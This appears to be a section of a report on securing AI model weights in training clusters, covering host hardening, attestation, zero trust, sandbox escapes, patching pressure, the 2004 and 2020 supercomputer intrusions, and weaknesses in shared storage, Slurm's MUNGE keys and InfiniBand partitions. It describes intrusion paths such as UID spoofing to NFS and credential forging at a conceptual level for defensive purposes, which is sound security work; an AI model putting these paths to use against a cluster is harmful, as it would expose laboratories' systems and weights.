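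SDSC's four good years are encouraging but weak evidence, because they cover only one site, leave out the Outback and include only the intrusions that staff noticed. Singer wrote that nobody had data showing whether sites with firewalls suffered fewer compromises. Another intrusion followed in 2004, when attackers broke into a series of research centres. In *Effective and non-intrusive security within NERSC’s Open Science HPC environment* (2016), a talk on a different supercomputing centre, Singer described a combination of network monitoring, two-factor login and analysis of host data, and said that routine attacks remained "surprisingly effective".

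### A current host, from power-on to its first checkpoint

Each of San Diego's measures has a stronger successor. Suppose a host in a training cluster has just been switched on and will need to read a checkpoint.

A machine's defence begins with verified boot. Code that the manufacturer built into the hardware checks the digital signature on the host's firmware, the firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, and that program checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a signature is wrong, the start-up stops. Guo and Tomlinson recommend building on such a "hardware root of trust" because malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a new disk. SDSC's great reinstallation would not have removed it. A signature shows only who approved the software, so an old version with a known flaw will still pass unless the owner has revoked it. Each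 host's management controller has its own firmware, which needs separate protection.

Next, the host has to prove to other machines what it has started, which is called attestation. At each stage of start-up, the host computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next component and adds it to a register in a security chip. Software can extend this register but can't set it to a value of its choice:

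new value = H(old value followed by H(component))

H is the hash function. Changing any component, or the order of the components, changes the final value. A verifier on another machine sends the host a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register's value. The verifier then compares the value with the one it expects from the approved software. Because the random number is new each time, an intruder can't replay an old answer. This check serves the same purpose as cfengine's nightly comparison, but a different machine judges the result. It covers only the start-up, so it doesn't detect an intruder who later exploits a flaw in the running kernel, which leaves the register unchanged. A laboratory can also release decryption keys only to hosts that pass attestation.

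If the host passes, an internal authority gives it a certificate that ties its identity to a cryptographic key and expires within, say, eight hours. SDSC's ban on reusable passwords defeated people who eavesdropped on the network, but an intruder could still steal a key from a disk and use it for years. With a short-lived certificate, the intruder has to stay on the machine or keep coming back, which gives defenders more chances to detect them.

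When the host contacts the storage server, mutual authentication requires each to prove its identity to the other before any data moves. SDSC's file server recognised clients by their network addresses, which an intruder on the same network might be able to forge.

Each host should run a minimal software image containing only what its jobs need. Extra services can easily get in unnoticed. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that scans by the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers exposing an NVIDIA monitoring program to the internet with no login. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations, and their data listed over 12,000 accelerators, worth about $100 million. About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages that let anyone overload the program and crash it. Lava first blamed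 the operators, but then found that NVIDIA's unmodified official container behaved this way. The exposed data described hardware and workloads, not model weights. A second monitoring tool, exposed on 12,096 hosts, revealed details such as firmware versions and in some cases kernel versions, which an attacker can use to choose which flaws to try. A firewall would have hidden both tools from the internet, but not from an intruder on a neighbouring host.

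Finally, the researcher's job runs in a sandbox, usually a container or virtual machine, that should give it access only to its own files and accelerators.

### Why one machine will fall anyway

Good hardening lowers the chance that any given machine falls, but a large cluster has many machines. Suppose there are 5,000, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. The figure is only for illustration. The chance that at least one falls is

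1 − (1 − 0.001)^5000 ≈ 1 − e^(−5) ≈ 99.3 percent

On average, five machines are compromised each year. To cut the annual chance of any compromise to 10 percent, the laboratory would have to reduce each machine's risk to about 0.002 percent. That would mean making every host nearly fifty times safer, which no security team can count on achieving.

The laboratory gains more by limiting what a fallen machine can reach. If only 50 of the 5,000 hosts can read the weights, and control of any other host gives an intruder no help in reaching them, the relevant calculation is

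1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 4.9 percent

The hosts are as vulnerable as before, but the risk to the weights is about a twentieth of what it was. The second condition is hard to meet because hosts share storage, administrators and credentials.

Assuming independence is also generous, because machines built from one image have the same flaws, and a method that works on one will probably work on all. Suppose that, on top of the separate risks, an attacker has a 5 percent chance each year of finding a flaw in the shared image that works on any host. The risk to the 50 hosts rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.951, or about 9.6 percent. Cutting the number of hosts from 50 to 5 now lowers the risk only to 5.5 percent, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from the image.

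The 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike, an example in Richardson's *Key learnings from the days the digital world stood still*, hit 8.5 million Windows devices, which shows how far an accidental fault can spread when machines share software. Singer conceded that a mistake in SDSC's reference would likewise reach every machine, but he accepted this because the alternative was a network of machines whose configuration nobody knew. He was probably right about the hosts themselves, since a mixture of operating systems on the compute hosts would multiply the patching and testing. Variety is more useful between layers, because a single flaw is less likely to compromise both the gateway in front of the weights and the hosts behind it if they run different software.

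### Zero trust

Google reached a similar conclusion about its office network. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about the company's BeyondCorp project, traces the project to Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. According to *BeyondCorp* (2014), anyone who breached the perimeter had fairly easy access to the privileged network inside. Google set out to remove the network's privileged status, move its internal applications to the internet, and check each request before granting access.

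*BeyondCorp: Design to Deployment at Google* (2016) describes an inventory service that continuously collects information about every known device. Gateways, such as SSH servers and web proxies, can then require a minimum level of trust before they let a request through. For example, a laptop that had missed its updates might lose access to source code but keep access to the staff directory. Google considered building these checks into each application, but *BeyondCorp: The Access Proxy* explains that this would have been too slow, so the company put a shared proxy in front of the applications. Traffic therefore still passes through a guarded gateway, but Google no longer assumes that a request from inside its network deserves more trust.

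*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) turned the approach into NIST guidance. Its definition adds that each request should get only the access it needs, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". In this model, a policy engine decides whether to allow a request, using the organisation's rules and information about the user and the device, including missing patches. A policy administrator sets up the connection or shuts it down. The traffic passes through an enforcement point, which allows or blocks it.

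Rose and colleagues call everything beyond the gate an implicit trust zone. They compare it to the part of an airport past the security check, where passengers and staff mix freely because they have all passed screening. The zone should be as small as possible. If a cluster has one gate in front of its entire storage system, an intruder with a single researcher's access can try to open every file. If each model's weights have their own gate, the intruder gets only what that researcher was using.

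Host-level hardening and zero trust are often confused. Hardening makes a machine difficult to take over, while zero trust limits the requests that the machine can successfully make afterwards. They also depend on each other. A policy engine that checks a laptop's patches needs accurate information, and an intruder with administrator access to the laptop may be able to fake it. Attestation helps, within the limits already described. The policy engine also needs strong protection, because whoever controls it can approve any request. Rose and colleagues list subversion of this decision process among the threats to zero trust systems.

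Rose and colleagues observe that most definitions of zero trust still involve perimeters of some kind, often very small ones around individual resources, and they expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter-based defence. Their principles don't cover anonymous public services, because a company can't impose its rules on strangers' devices. An AI laboratory can use zero trust for its researchers and servers, but it will need other controls for the public users of its models.

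### Escapes from the sandbox

Once an intruder with a stolen account has submitted a job, only the sandbox stands between that job and the rest of the host.

Containers are the usual sandbox, and all the containers on a host share its kernel. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities were published in 2026, up to about October. Most of them will not let anyone escape from a container, but a few are enough. An AI system built by the security company XBOW found one in rarely examined code written for IBM mainframes, which a reorganisation of the kernel had made reachable on ordinary machines. Exploiting it requires permission to administer the network, which many privileged containers have, so a laboratory that withholds this permission is safe from that flaw.

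Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* (2026) describes another flaw, which an ordinary local user could exploit to become administrator and escape a container. A misplaced exclamation mark had reversed a test in the kernel's packet-filtering code. The kernel's developers corrected it on 5 February 2026, and the company Exodus Intelligence published a full technical description on 8 June. A host that started a four-month training run in early February without the fix would still have been vulnerable when the description came out.

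Many cloud services use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to give containers access to accelerators. In 2025 the security company Wiz discovered that a malicious container could use the toolkit to take full control of the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a three-line exploit for the flaw, which was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Another flaw, in 2026, was a race condition, in which an attacker changes something between the moment a program checks it and the moment the program uses it. Wiz's *CVE-2026-24260* warns that the damage may reach the host, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers an updated version but no acceptable stopgap for those who can't install it. NVIDIA's drivers have had serious flaws too. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* covers an update that fixed 14 of them, the worst rated 8.8. Administrators can't remove the driver from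 a training host as they could a web server, because the host needs it to use the accelerator.

Virtual machines give better separation because each runs its own kernel. Specialists quoted by Cybernews recommend microVMs (small virtual machines) for any job the operator doesn't trust. But *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, October 2026) describes a flaw that let a virtual machine read its host's memory in sandboxes that the cloud company Vercel was running for customers. Researchers managed to run their own code on the host only in laboratory tests. That limit is less reassuring for an AI laboratory than for most companies, because a thief of weights only needs to read, and the host's memory may hold the weights or the keys to them.

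NVIDIA's OpenShell, a product designed to contain AI agents, also had a flaw, rated 9.9 for severity, that let programs escape its sandbox, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026).

In a Rowhammer attack, a program exploits the hardware by accessing certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that flipped bits in a graphics card's memory to gain administrator rights on the host, even though the memory had error correction. The RTX A6000 is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Large training clusters mostly use accelerators with high-bandwidth memory, which is built differently, so the attack may not work on them. The attack still shows that a job confined to the accelerator can sometimes attack the host.

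### Patching in a hurry

All these flaws have or will have patches, and the number of patches has grown sharply. Microsoft fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities in November 2026, up from 63 in November 2025, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The two previous months were similar, with more than 1,400 updates in October and nearly 1,000 in September, according to NDTV's *AI Could Cause More Tech Outages*. Across all software, researchers had published more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by November, over twice the total for 2025. Josh Bressers of the research company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

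Few of these flaws lead to known attacks. Bressers counted 1,363 that attackers had exploited, or about 1.4 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026). A team that could tell which flaws mattered would have a manageable job. But the count covers only the attacks that defenders have noticed, and a state that wanted a laboratory's weights would try to use flaws that aren't on the list.

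The time available for patching is also shrinking. Guo and Tomlinson write that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed use has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018, but they give no unit, so the number is of little use. Observer reports that attackers exploit some flaws within days of disclosure, which is easier to plan around. Once a manufacturer releases a patch, every host that has not installed it is in more danger than before, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that Google has found attackers using language models to speed up this work.

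Installing patches quickly can disrupt systems, as apparently happened at the US National Security Agency (NSA) in November. AI had helped uncover two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October the NSA, the FBI and CISA told organisations to patch immediately or take the affected systems offline. On 17 November the NSA's own classified network went down. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several sources who connected the outage to the PHP patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, publicly made the same connection, although the NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

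The evidence is mixed on whether hurried patching caused the outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the same week, though many people blamed it. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, but did not disclose what the fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update. The FAA's failure began with hardware maintenance and had nothing to do with a security flaw. Officials found no sign of an attack or a common cause. It is still plausible that hurried patching can cause outages. In WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*, Senator Mark Warner describes pressure to patch systems immediately and "often all at once", and in The Straits Times' report a security executive says emergency patches often go in within hours, without full testing.

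San Diego's sequence of patching one machine, then volunteers' machines, then everyone's would catch many bad patches, but it would leave most machines exposed for longer. Long training runs add to the delay, because patching a host interrupts the run. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique that may help, in which the surviving hosts recompute only the work lost when a host fails mid-run, instead of returning to the last checkpoint. A laboratory that can survive unplanned failures this way should be able to take hosts out a few at a time, patch them and put them back. This will not work for every patch, since hosts with different driver versions may not run the same job correctly.

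Reducing the number of necessary patches is safer than installing them faster. A compute host without PHP had nothing to fix in October. The kernel and the accelerator software have to stay, and for these San Diego's order of priorities needs to change. San Diego put remotely exploitable flaws ahead of those that require an account on the machine, which makes sense where few people have accounts. On a research cluster, hundreds of people may have accounts, and a thief needs only one. A local kernel flaw is therefore urgent on any host that runs jobs from many users. The fix can wait a little longer on hosts that hold the most valuable weights and accept only a few reviewed jobs, provided the laboratory actually keeps everything else off them.

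## Break-ins at research computing centres in 2004 and 2020

In the spring of 2004, a few months after Singer's article on living without firewalls appeared, an intruder gained administrator ("root") control of eight of San Diego's several hundred hosts. Singer describes the attack in *Tempting Fate* (February 2005) and admits six mistakes. In 2020 attackers used much the same method on supercomputers across Europe. Both attacks began with an ordinary login, so they are a good test of how much protection a network boundary gives.

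### From a captured password to the file server

Reports of break-ins at other sites had started in December 2003. (The article says December 2004, apparently by mistake.) The intruder took over university machines and replaced the SSH client, the program people use to log in to other machines, with one that recorded usernames and passwords. One of San Diego's users logged in from such a machine at a partner institution. The altered client copied the user's password before SSH encrypted it to send over the network.

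San Diego's logs later showed this user logging in from the partner site and then, within a minute, from a cable modem in the Pacific Northwest. Logins followed from the first workstation to every other system where the user had an account.

The intruder then became administrator of a workstation, almost certainly through a flaw in its kernel. The staff had installed the patch for this flaw but had not rebooted the machine, so the old kernel was still running. An administrator can act as any user of a machine without knowing that user's password. The intruder chose a user with an account on the management host, from which the staff configured all the other machines, and logged in to that host from the workstation.

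At this point the intruder was one step from controlling all the managed machines, which accepted root commands from the management host. The intruder tried sudo, hoping that the administrator had entered a password recently enough that sudo would not require it again. The attempt failed, and sudo emailed the staff about it. They phoned the administrator whose account had been used, who knew nothing about the attempt. San Diego required separate credentials for administrator work, and Singer credits this with keeping the intruder from using sudo even with a user's ordinary password.

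The staff rebuilt the workstation and rebooted others waiting on the same patch. A couple of days later they found a second compromised host, which the intruder had entered through a different flaw whose patch was also waiting for a reboot. Both machines ran the Solaris 8 operating system, so the staff rebooted only machines running that version, and that weekend the intruder took over a Solaris 9 machine. They then rebooted nearly everything, but at midnight they left a few specialised hosts for their own administrators to restart in the morning. The intruder got to one of those first and used it to send insults to every email address he could find at the centre and the neighbouring university. Half of Singer's six mistakes were delays in rebooting.

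The fourth mistake was to let a spokesman tell the press that the intruder had not reached the centre's infrastructure. The day after the story ran, the intruder shut down a supercomputer's login machine and quoted the story in a message to its users. The fifth mistake was to run an unpatched file-transfer (FTP) server there, where it should not have been running, and the intruder probably got in through it.

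The sixth was the most serious for protecting files. The new file server accepted requests from ordinary programs as well as from the operating systems of trusted machines, without verifying the user identity sent with each request. An intruder with any ordinary account could therefore read and change nearly every user's files. Singer's team had assumed that the new server was immune to this old attack because the previous server had been. The intruder added login keys to other people's accounts, copied Singer's email and eventually erased a couple of home directories. San Diego then disconnected from the internet until it had changed the setting responsible.

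The centre had given a more favourable account while the attack was still going on, based only on what it had noticed by then. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's *SDSC Statement on Recent Widespread Cyber Attacks* (2004), dated 8 April, described a four-day intrusion, quick detection in each case and "no major interruptions in service".

San Diego's preparations limited the damage. Staff could reinstall a compromised host from the reference system in under two hours, mostly unattended, while another victim had to rebuild its machines by hand. The file server did not let a client machine's administrator write files as root. At a site without this rule, the intruder planted a program from one host and ran it with administrator rights on another. Afterwards, San Diego shortened its patch cycle from about a month and prioritised reboots over uptime.

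### Would a firewall have stopped it?

Singer argues that a firewall would not have kept the intruder out, because San Diego's users needed to log in over SSH and the intruder came in the same way, often from the same outside machines. He is right about the first entry. Some of the centres that NASA surveyed kept a list of permitted sites, but such a list would have had to admit the partner institution. It would have blocked the cable modem.

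His argument is weaker for the later stages. A firewall that blocked FTP would have hidden the forgotten server from the internet, but not from an intruder who already had accounts inside. It would have been more useful to let only a few machines reserved for administrators connect to the management host, because the intruder could not then have reached it from an ordinary workstation. Such a filter works only if the administrators' machines are not compromised. Singer knew of another site where the intruder took over the workstations staff used to manage other systems and obtained the root password there.

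A login gateway with two-factor authentication would probably have prevented the entry that San Diego recorded. Hinke and colleagues chose NASA's electronic fob partly because a user's password might be captured on a poorly protected remote system. A recorded login no longer works once the fob's code has changed. The intruder also added keys to users' accounts, but a key alone would not have been enough to get through the gateway from outside.

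Two-factor login would not have stopped every attack. An altered SSH client can read whatever passes through it, and a skilled intruder could use it to issue commands while the real user is logged in. Hinke and colleagues warn that people who reach the gateway through a chain of other machines expose their traffic on each one, and advise them to connect directly from their own computers. San Diego adopted two-factor login only for its critical infrastructure machines. Singer thought the tokens, and especially the work of supporting them, were too expensive for several thousand users. That objection is much weaker now that phones can generate the codes.

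San Diego had already isolated the file server from the internet, but this had little effect because the intruder was working from machines on the trusted networks. The missing setting would have stopped an intruder with an ordinary account, but not one with administrator rights on a trusted machine, who can make a request look as if it comes from the operating system. The server could have contained such an intruder only by checking users' identities itself or by offering each machine only the files it needed.

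### Transitive trust

When Singer explained the break-in to Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, Ranum blamed "transitive trust". San Diego trusted its users, and the users trusted whatever machines they were typing on, so San Diego's security depended on all those machines, most of which it didn't know about. If one in a thousand of its about 5,700 off-site users used a compromised machine in a given year, an intruder would collect five or six working logins.

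The method spread quickly because each compromised site supplied passwords for others. InternetNews' *Stanford's Linux Supercomputers Compromised* cited a Washington Post report that up to 20 institutions had been attacked. Several were partners in TeraGrid, a network linking American supercomputing centres. *Hackers breach supercomputer centers* (Roberts, 2004) quoted an official of the National Science Foundation, which funded TeraGrid, as saying that the intruder had compromised systems at the partner sites but none that belonged to TeraGrid itself. A password stolen at a partner site could still have given access to TeraGrid's systems if a researcher used it for both.

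A year later, Markoff and Bergman (2005) reported in *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators* that a single intruder or small group had penetrated thousands of systems. Investigators watched the intruder use the University of Minnesota's network as a base. In two days, the intruder tried more than 100 locations and gained root access at more than 50. Attention centred on a 16-year-old in Uppsala, Sweden. On RAND's scale, this looks more like the work of an amateur or a lone professional than of a state.

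Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre found that issuing new passwords did not keep intruders out. On 16 June 2004, Nixon told the centre's users in *Security breach* (2004) that intruders had entered with passwords stolen at Chalmers, another Swedish university. The centre disabled every account and sent out new passwords on paper. Eight days later, Nixon reported in *Yet another intrusion* (2004) that somebody had stolen and used one of the new passwords. The centre then disconnected itself from all other networks while it examined every machine. At the end of the month, Nixon reported in *System status* (2004) that the centre's cluster Monolith was still down and that users of another machine were waiting for another set of passwords. Replacing a password does not help if its owner types the new one on a compromised machine, and the centre could not clean machines at other universities.

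By 2011 Nixon was leading incident response for EGI, a federation of more than 300 research computing sites in about 60 countries. In *Compromised clusters used for bitcoin mining* (2011), he described a "well-known cycle" in which an intruder enters with stolen SSH credentials, exploits a local flaw to gain administrator access and installs altered SSH software to collect more credentials. The only thing new that year was that the intruders used the clusters to mine bitcoin.

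### The European intrusions of May 2020

Attackers broke into research computing centres again in May 2020. *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (The Block, 2020) quotes an alert from EGI's security team that an attacker was "hopping from one victim to another" with stolen SSH credentials. According to HEXUS, the University of Edinburgh's ARCHER and five machines in the German state network bwHPC closed on the same day, and incidents in Barcelona, Bavaria, Dresden, Jülich, Munich and Zurich followed within the week. WeLiveSecurity (2020) relayed an estimate of up to nine affected supercomputers in Germany. These counts come from news reports and mix confirmed intrusions with precautionary shutdowns. EGI (2020) stated on 20 May that it had no evidence of any effect on the data centres in its federation.

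*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), the fullest account from a victim, describes the response at the University of Bath, whose cluster Balena had about 400 users. Late on Monday 11 May 2020, Bath's technical staff received a warning about ARCHER in an email with an uninformative subject line. By the next afternoon they had found that one account involved in the attack also had access to Balena. That evening they blocked outgoing connections, although they saw no sign that the attackers had gained administrator access. On Wednesday they concluded that the attackers did have it, and they took Balena offline. It returned nine days later, on 22 May. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ARCHER was still down after a week, while its staff replaced every password and SSH key.

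SSH keys had changed the entry route only slightly since 2004. A user keeps a private key on one machine and places the matching public key on each machine they want to reach, so they can log in without typing a password or sending one over the network. But if the private key has no passphrase, anyone who takes over the machine where it is stored can use it. The administrator of the receiving machine can't tell whether the key has a passphrase or where it is stored. The user's SSH files, which Davenport considers very useful to an attacker, also list the machines the user has visited and can include the username, the key and the route through any gateway.

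Nobody has publicly established how the attackers became administrators. *European supercomputers hacked to mine Monero* (De Maesschalck, 2020) relayed a security analyst's view that they appeared to have used a Linux kernel flaw already known in 2019. If so, prompt patching would have stopped them at this step. Davenport thinks they used a flaw that nobody had yet reported, and in June 2026 he wrote that people without access to classified information still did not know what it was. His view probably deserves more weight because he was close to the investigation. Either way, Bath is not a good test of patching, because it updated Balena only once a year. Jobs could run for a week, and clearing the machine of jobs could take longer.

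Recovery was also much slower than at San Diego. Balena ran an old version of its operating system, and the company that had assembled it had gone out of business. The staff tried to rebuild it on a newer version but had trouble with the file system. They eventually restored the old version with updates, without knowing whether the updates fixed the vulnerability.

The attackers' purpose is disputed too. According to EGI's alert, it was to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. The University of Edinburgh denied that the ARCHER incident had anything to do with mining, and Davenport suspects that mining was camouflage. Cado Security connected the British attacks to one of two incidents that EGI had described, because the attackers had left the same two files in both, one to load their software and one to remove traces from the logs. Bath received a warning about files with almost identical names.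 The same tools were therefore probably used at several sites, but this doesn't establish the attackers' purpose.

Most of the changes afterwards concerned credentials and updates. The Flemish centres found no intrusion but still revoked every SSH key uploaded before 20 May (VSC, *Security measures 20 May 2020*, 2020). Bath made everyone who had been active on Balena during the attack change their university password. Its next cluster had two sets of login machines, so staff can update one while researchers use the other. In *Security operations*, a talk for EGI's security team, Gabriel (2023) drew lessons from the 2004 intrusions that apply equally to 2020: avoiding password logins where possible, looking for keys without passphrases, and automatically controlling the keys of privileged accounts. Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre now offers two-factor login and advises users not to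 log in to one system and continue from there to another (*Login Security*).

Warnings spread between sites more slowly than the attackers did. The centre in Jülich told Cray, ARCHER's manufacturer, in Germany. Cray's German staff told its British office, which told ARCHER's staff. At Bath, the mail system classified the team's messages about the incident as spam. A laboratory that shares users with other sites needs to arrange in advance a way to hear about their break-ins within hours.

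### How far the evidence goes

San Diego's nearly four years without an intrusion and the break-ins of 2004 do not reliably show whether host-level hardening works. San Diego's record leaves out unmanaged machines, has no comparison group, and covers only a few years. If intrusions strike a site at random, once every two years on average, its chance of going four years without one is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. Among dozens of research centres, several would have such a record by luck, and their staff would be the most likely to write articles about it.

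The 2004 attack doesn't show that perimeters work better either. Markoff and Bergman report that the same intruder entered the network of Cisco, a manufacturer of routers and firewalls, with passwords that a legitimate user had sent from a compromised computer. In a 2009 announcement, *Swedish National Charged with Hacking and Theft of Trade Secrets*, the U.S. Department of Justice also alleged intrusions in May and October 2004 at NASA's Advanced Supercomputing Division, the home of Columbia. The indictment is only an accusation and gives no details of NASA's defences at the time.

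No later study seems to have compared intrusion rates at centres that rely on perimeters and centres that rely on hardened hosts. NASA's survey of seven centres came closest to providing a sample, but it recorded their designs and not their break-ins. A fair comparison would be difficult because most centres use some of both approaches and many never publish their incidents. A centre with good host logs will also discover more intrusions than one without, and so will appear less secure. Arguments for either approach therefore have to rely on how particular attacks worked, which is weaker evidence than a measured difference in intrusion rates but better than a count of years without a reported break-in.

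### When the aim is to copy one file

The intruders in these cases were easier to notice than a thief of model weights would be. The one at San Diego sent abusive emails and shut down a supercomputer, and mining takes up processors that researchers are waiting to use. A thief who wants one file doesn't need to do any of this, and may not need to become an administrator if the stolen account can already read the weights. In that case, there would be no failed sudo command like the one that alerted San Diego.

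The theft of Singer's email is a better guide. San Diego's logs contained no suspicious login to his account. He learned of the theft only because somebody at another university found what appeared to be a copy of his inbox there and telephoned him. The messages dated from a couple of weeks after staff at San Diego thought they had cleaned everything up, and it took them a few more weeks to work out how the intruder had reached the messages. Bath similarly had no evidence either way, during its investigation, about whether the attackers had taken anything. It had at least told its users to keep sensitive data off the cluster, but an AI laboratory can't keep its weights off its own clusters.

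Detecting an intruder quickly does not prevent theft if the intruder can copy the file before anyone responds. In May 2004, security specialists from the supercomputing centres watched the intruder capture the passwords to Cisco's computers. They warned Cisco, but the intruder copied the source code for its routers before the company could respond. Being able to rebuild a host in two hours, as San Diego could, would not have prevented the theft.

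Neither Singer's changes nor those after 2020 limited outgoing data. *Securing NASA's Most Powerful Supercomputer* (Hinke, 2016) shows that NASA still did not restrict file transfers out of its enclave. NASA recorded traffic in both directions, but better detection of unauthorised data removal was still a research goal.

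## Storage, interconnects and management controllers that machines share

A thief who can't take over a host that holds the weights may still reach them through something the host shares with other machines, as the San Diego intruder reached other people's files through the file server. Confining the weights to 50 of 5,000 hosts helps only if an intruder gains nothing from controlling the other hosts. In a training cluster an intruder usually does gain from controlling them, because the machines work as one computer. They read the same storage, take jobs from the same scheduler and exchange data over the same interconnect (the fast network between hosts). Administrators control them through small management computers built into each server.

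The outer perimeter does little to protect these shared parts, because anyone whose job the scheduler accepts is already inside it. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the American think tank FAI, found that widely used security standards concentrate on traffic into and out of a data centre, while most of a training cluster's traffic runs between its own machines, in volumes that make inspection much less useful.

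### File and object storage

A file server has to identify the user behind each request. In the traditional form of NFS, the standard way for Unix machines to share files, the server relies entirely on the host for the user's identity. When a researcher opens a file, the host's operating system sends the researcher's user number with the request, and the server checks that number against the file's permissions.

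An intruder with root on one host controls its operating system and can send the file server any user ID. Servers commonly refuse requests that carry root's ID, but the intruder can switch to the ID of a researcher who is allowed to read the checkpoints. Compromising one host therefore gives access to nearly every file the server shares with it. If the host also has write access, the intruder can change another user's start-up script and wait for that user to run it on a better-protected machine.

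The easiest remedy is to share fewer files with each host. An NFS server keeps a list of the directories it exports and the hosts that may mount each one. If it exports the checkpoint directory only to the 50 hosts that need it, other hosts can't open it, whatever user ID they send. Clusters often export everything to every host because the scheduler may place a job on any of them. The export list also relies on network addresses to identify hosts, unless they prove their identity in a stronger way.

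Another remedy is to make users prove who they are, for instance with the Kerberos tickets that San Diego used for logins. An attacker with root on a host can steal the tickets of people working on it, but not those of people who have never used it. Tickets usually expire within a day or so and a training job may run for weeks, so some service has to renew them, and that service becomes a target.

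Object storage normally requires each request to be signed with a secret key, so the server doesn't have to rely on the host to identify the user. But if a team puts one long-lived key in a configuration file on every host, the server is relying on the host again. Per-job credentials avoid this. When a job starts, the scheduler or a separate service issues a key that can read one checkpoint and write to one directory, and the key expires when the job ends.

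An intruder on a host within that job still gets the checkpoint. If 100 hosts each hold a hundredth of a 2-terabyte model, a stricter system could give each host a key to only its own 20 gigabytes. This would protect the weights less in some common training methods, where each host receives the other slices over the interconnect at every step.

### The scheduler and its keys

A scheduler has to be able to start a program on any host as any user. In Slurm, a service with root privileges runs on each host and carries out the central controller's commands. An intruder who can send commands as the controller can therefore, without breaking into the hosts that hold the weights, start a job there as a user who is allowed to read them.

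Many Slurm clusters use a program called MUNGE to verify who sent a request. Every host holds a copy of the same secret key. When a user submits a job, MUNGE on that host issues a credential containing the user's ID, and MUNGE on the receiving host uses the key to check it. Because the same key creates and checks credentials, an intruder with root on a single host can read the key and forge credentials for any user in the cluster.

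Until February 2026, an intruder might not have needed root to forge MUNGE credentials. Dunlap (2026), in *CVE-2026-25506*, announced a flaw that let an ordinary local user extract key material from MUNGE's memory and forge them. Dunlap, who maintains MUNGE, had no indication that attackers were using the flaw. OSG (2026), a consortium that supports research computing, warned its sites that a forger could impersonate even root. The flaw affected every release from 0.5 to 0.5.17, and version 0.5.18 fixes it. But the patch doesn't invalidate a key that an intruder has already copied, so Dunlap also advised sites to schedule maintenance to replace their keys. That maintenance would interrupt a long training run.

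Guo and Tomlinson say AI data centres increasingly use Kubernetes to manage containers. If administrators configure it well, it better limits the damage from a compromised host. Its central services, called the control plane, record what should run and assign containers to hosts. Each host has its own certificate, and the standard restrictions let it read only the passwords and keys that its own containers need. Root access to one host then exposes the jobs on that host but not the whole cluster.

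Clusters often run monitoring or storage software with broad permissions on every host, and an intruder on any host can steal those permissions. A user who is allowed to start "privileged" containers can take over the host beneath them, so the control plane should reject researchers' requests to start such containers. An intruder who gains administrator access to the control plane itself can read the stored keys and start containers anywhere. A protected group of hosts needs its own scheduler with separate keys, because neither Slurm nor Kubernetes can make the group safe if its scheduler also accepts requests from the general research cluster.

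### The interconnect

Hosts in a training job exchange data through remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network adapter in one machine reads or writes another machine's memory directly, with little work for either processor. According to the cloud company Oracle, this includes both ordinary memory and the memory of the accelerators, where the weights are during training. Because the data bypasses the operating system, a host-based firewall cannot check most of it.

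InfiniBand, a network widely used in supercomputers, divides machines into partitions. Each packet carries a 16-bit partition key, of which 15 bits give the partition's number and one bit gives the type of membership. Write *v* for the number and *m* for membership, with *m* = 1 for a full member and *m* = 0 for a limited one. Two ports can communicate if

*v*₁ = *v*₂ and *m*₁ + *m*₂ ≥ 1

Two limited members of a partition can't communicate with each other. Oracle makes every customer's host a limited member of the default partition, so on that partition the host can reach the network's controller but not other customers. Each customer's cluster also has its own partition, where all the hosts are full members.

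The controller, called the subnet manager, assigns the partitions. The adapter and the switch it connects to both enforce them. NVIDIA, which makes most of this equipment, describes the partition keys as access tokens. They keep a packet out of the wrong partition but don't encrypt it, so they don't hide its contents from anyone who can read the traffic.

InfiniBand's designers assumed a single trusted organisation, but Oracle rents out whole machines and gives customers root on them, so it had to plan for hostile hosts. The subnet manager recognises each adapter by a 64-bit identifier, and Oracle found that anyone with root on a host can change it. An intruder might then copy another machine's identifier to pass as a member of its partition, or to make the manager shut out both machines. NVIDIA's guide presents these identifiers as a protection against impersonation, but later says that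 an untrusted adapter might report a false one.

Oracle records every identifier at the factory and gives the subnet manager a map of which adapter belongs on which switch port. If the wrong identifier appears on a port, the manager disables only that port. Oracle also gives each device its own management key, which it changes daily, and locks the adapters so that a customer's host can't send the manager's commands. Oracle reports no figures on attempted attacks, but the design is sound because it doesn't rely on software under the customer's control.

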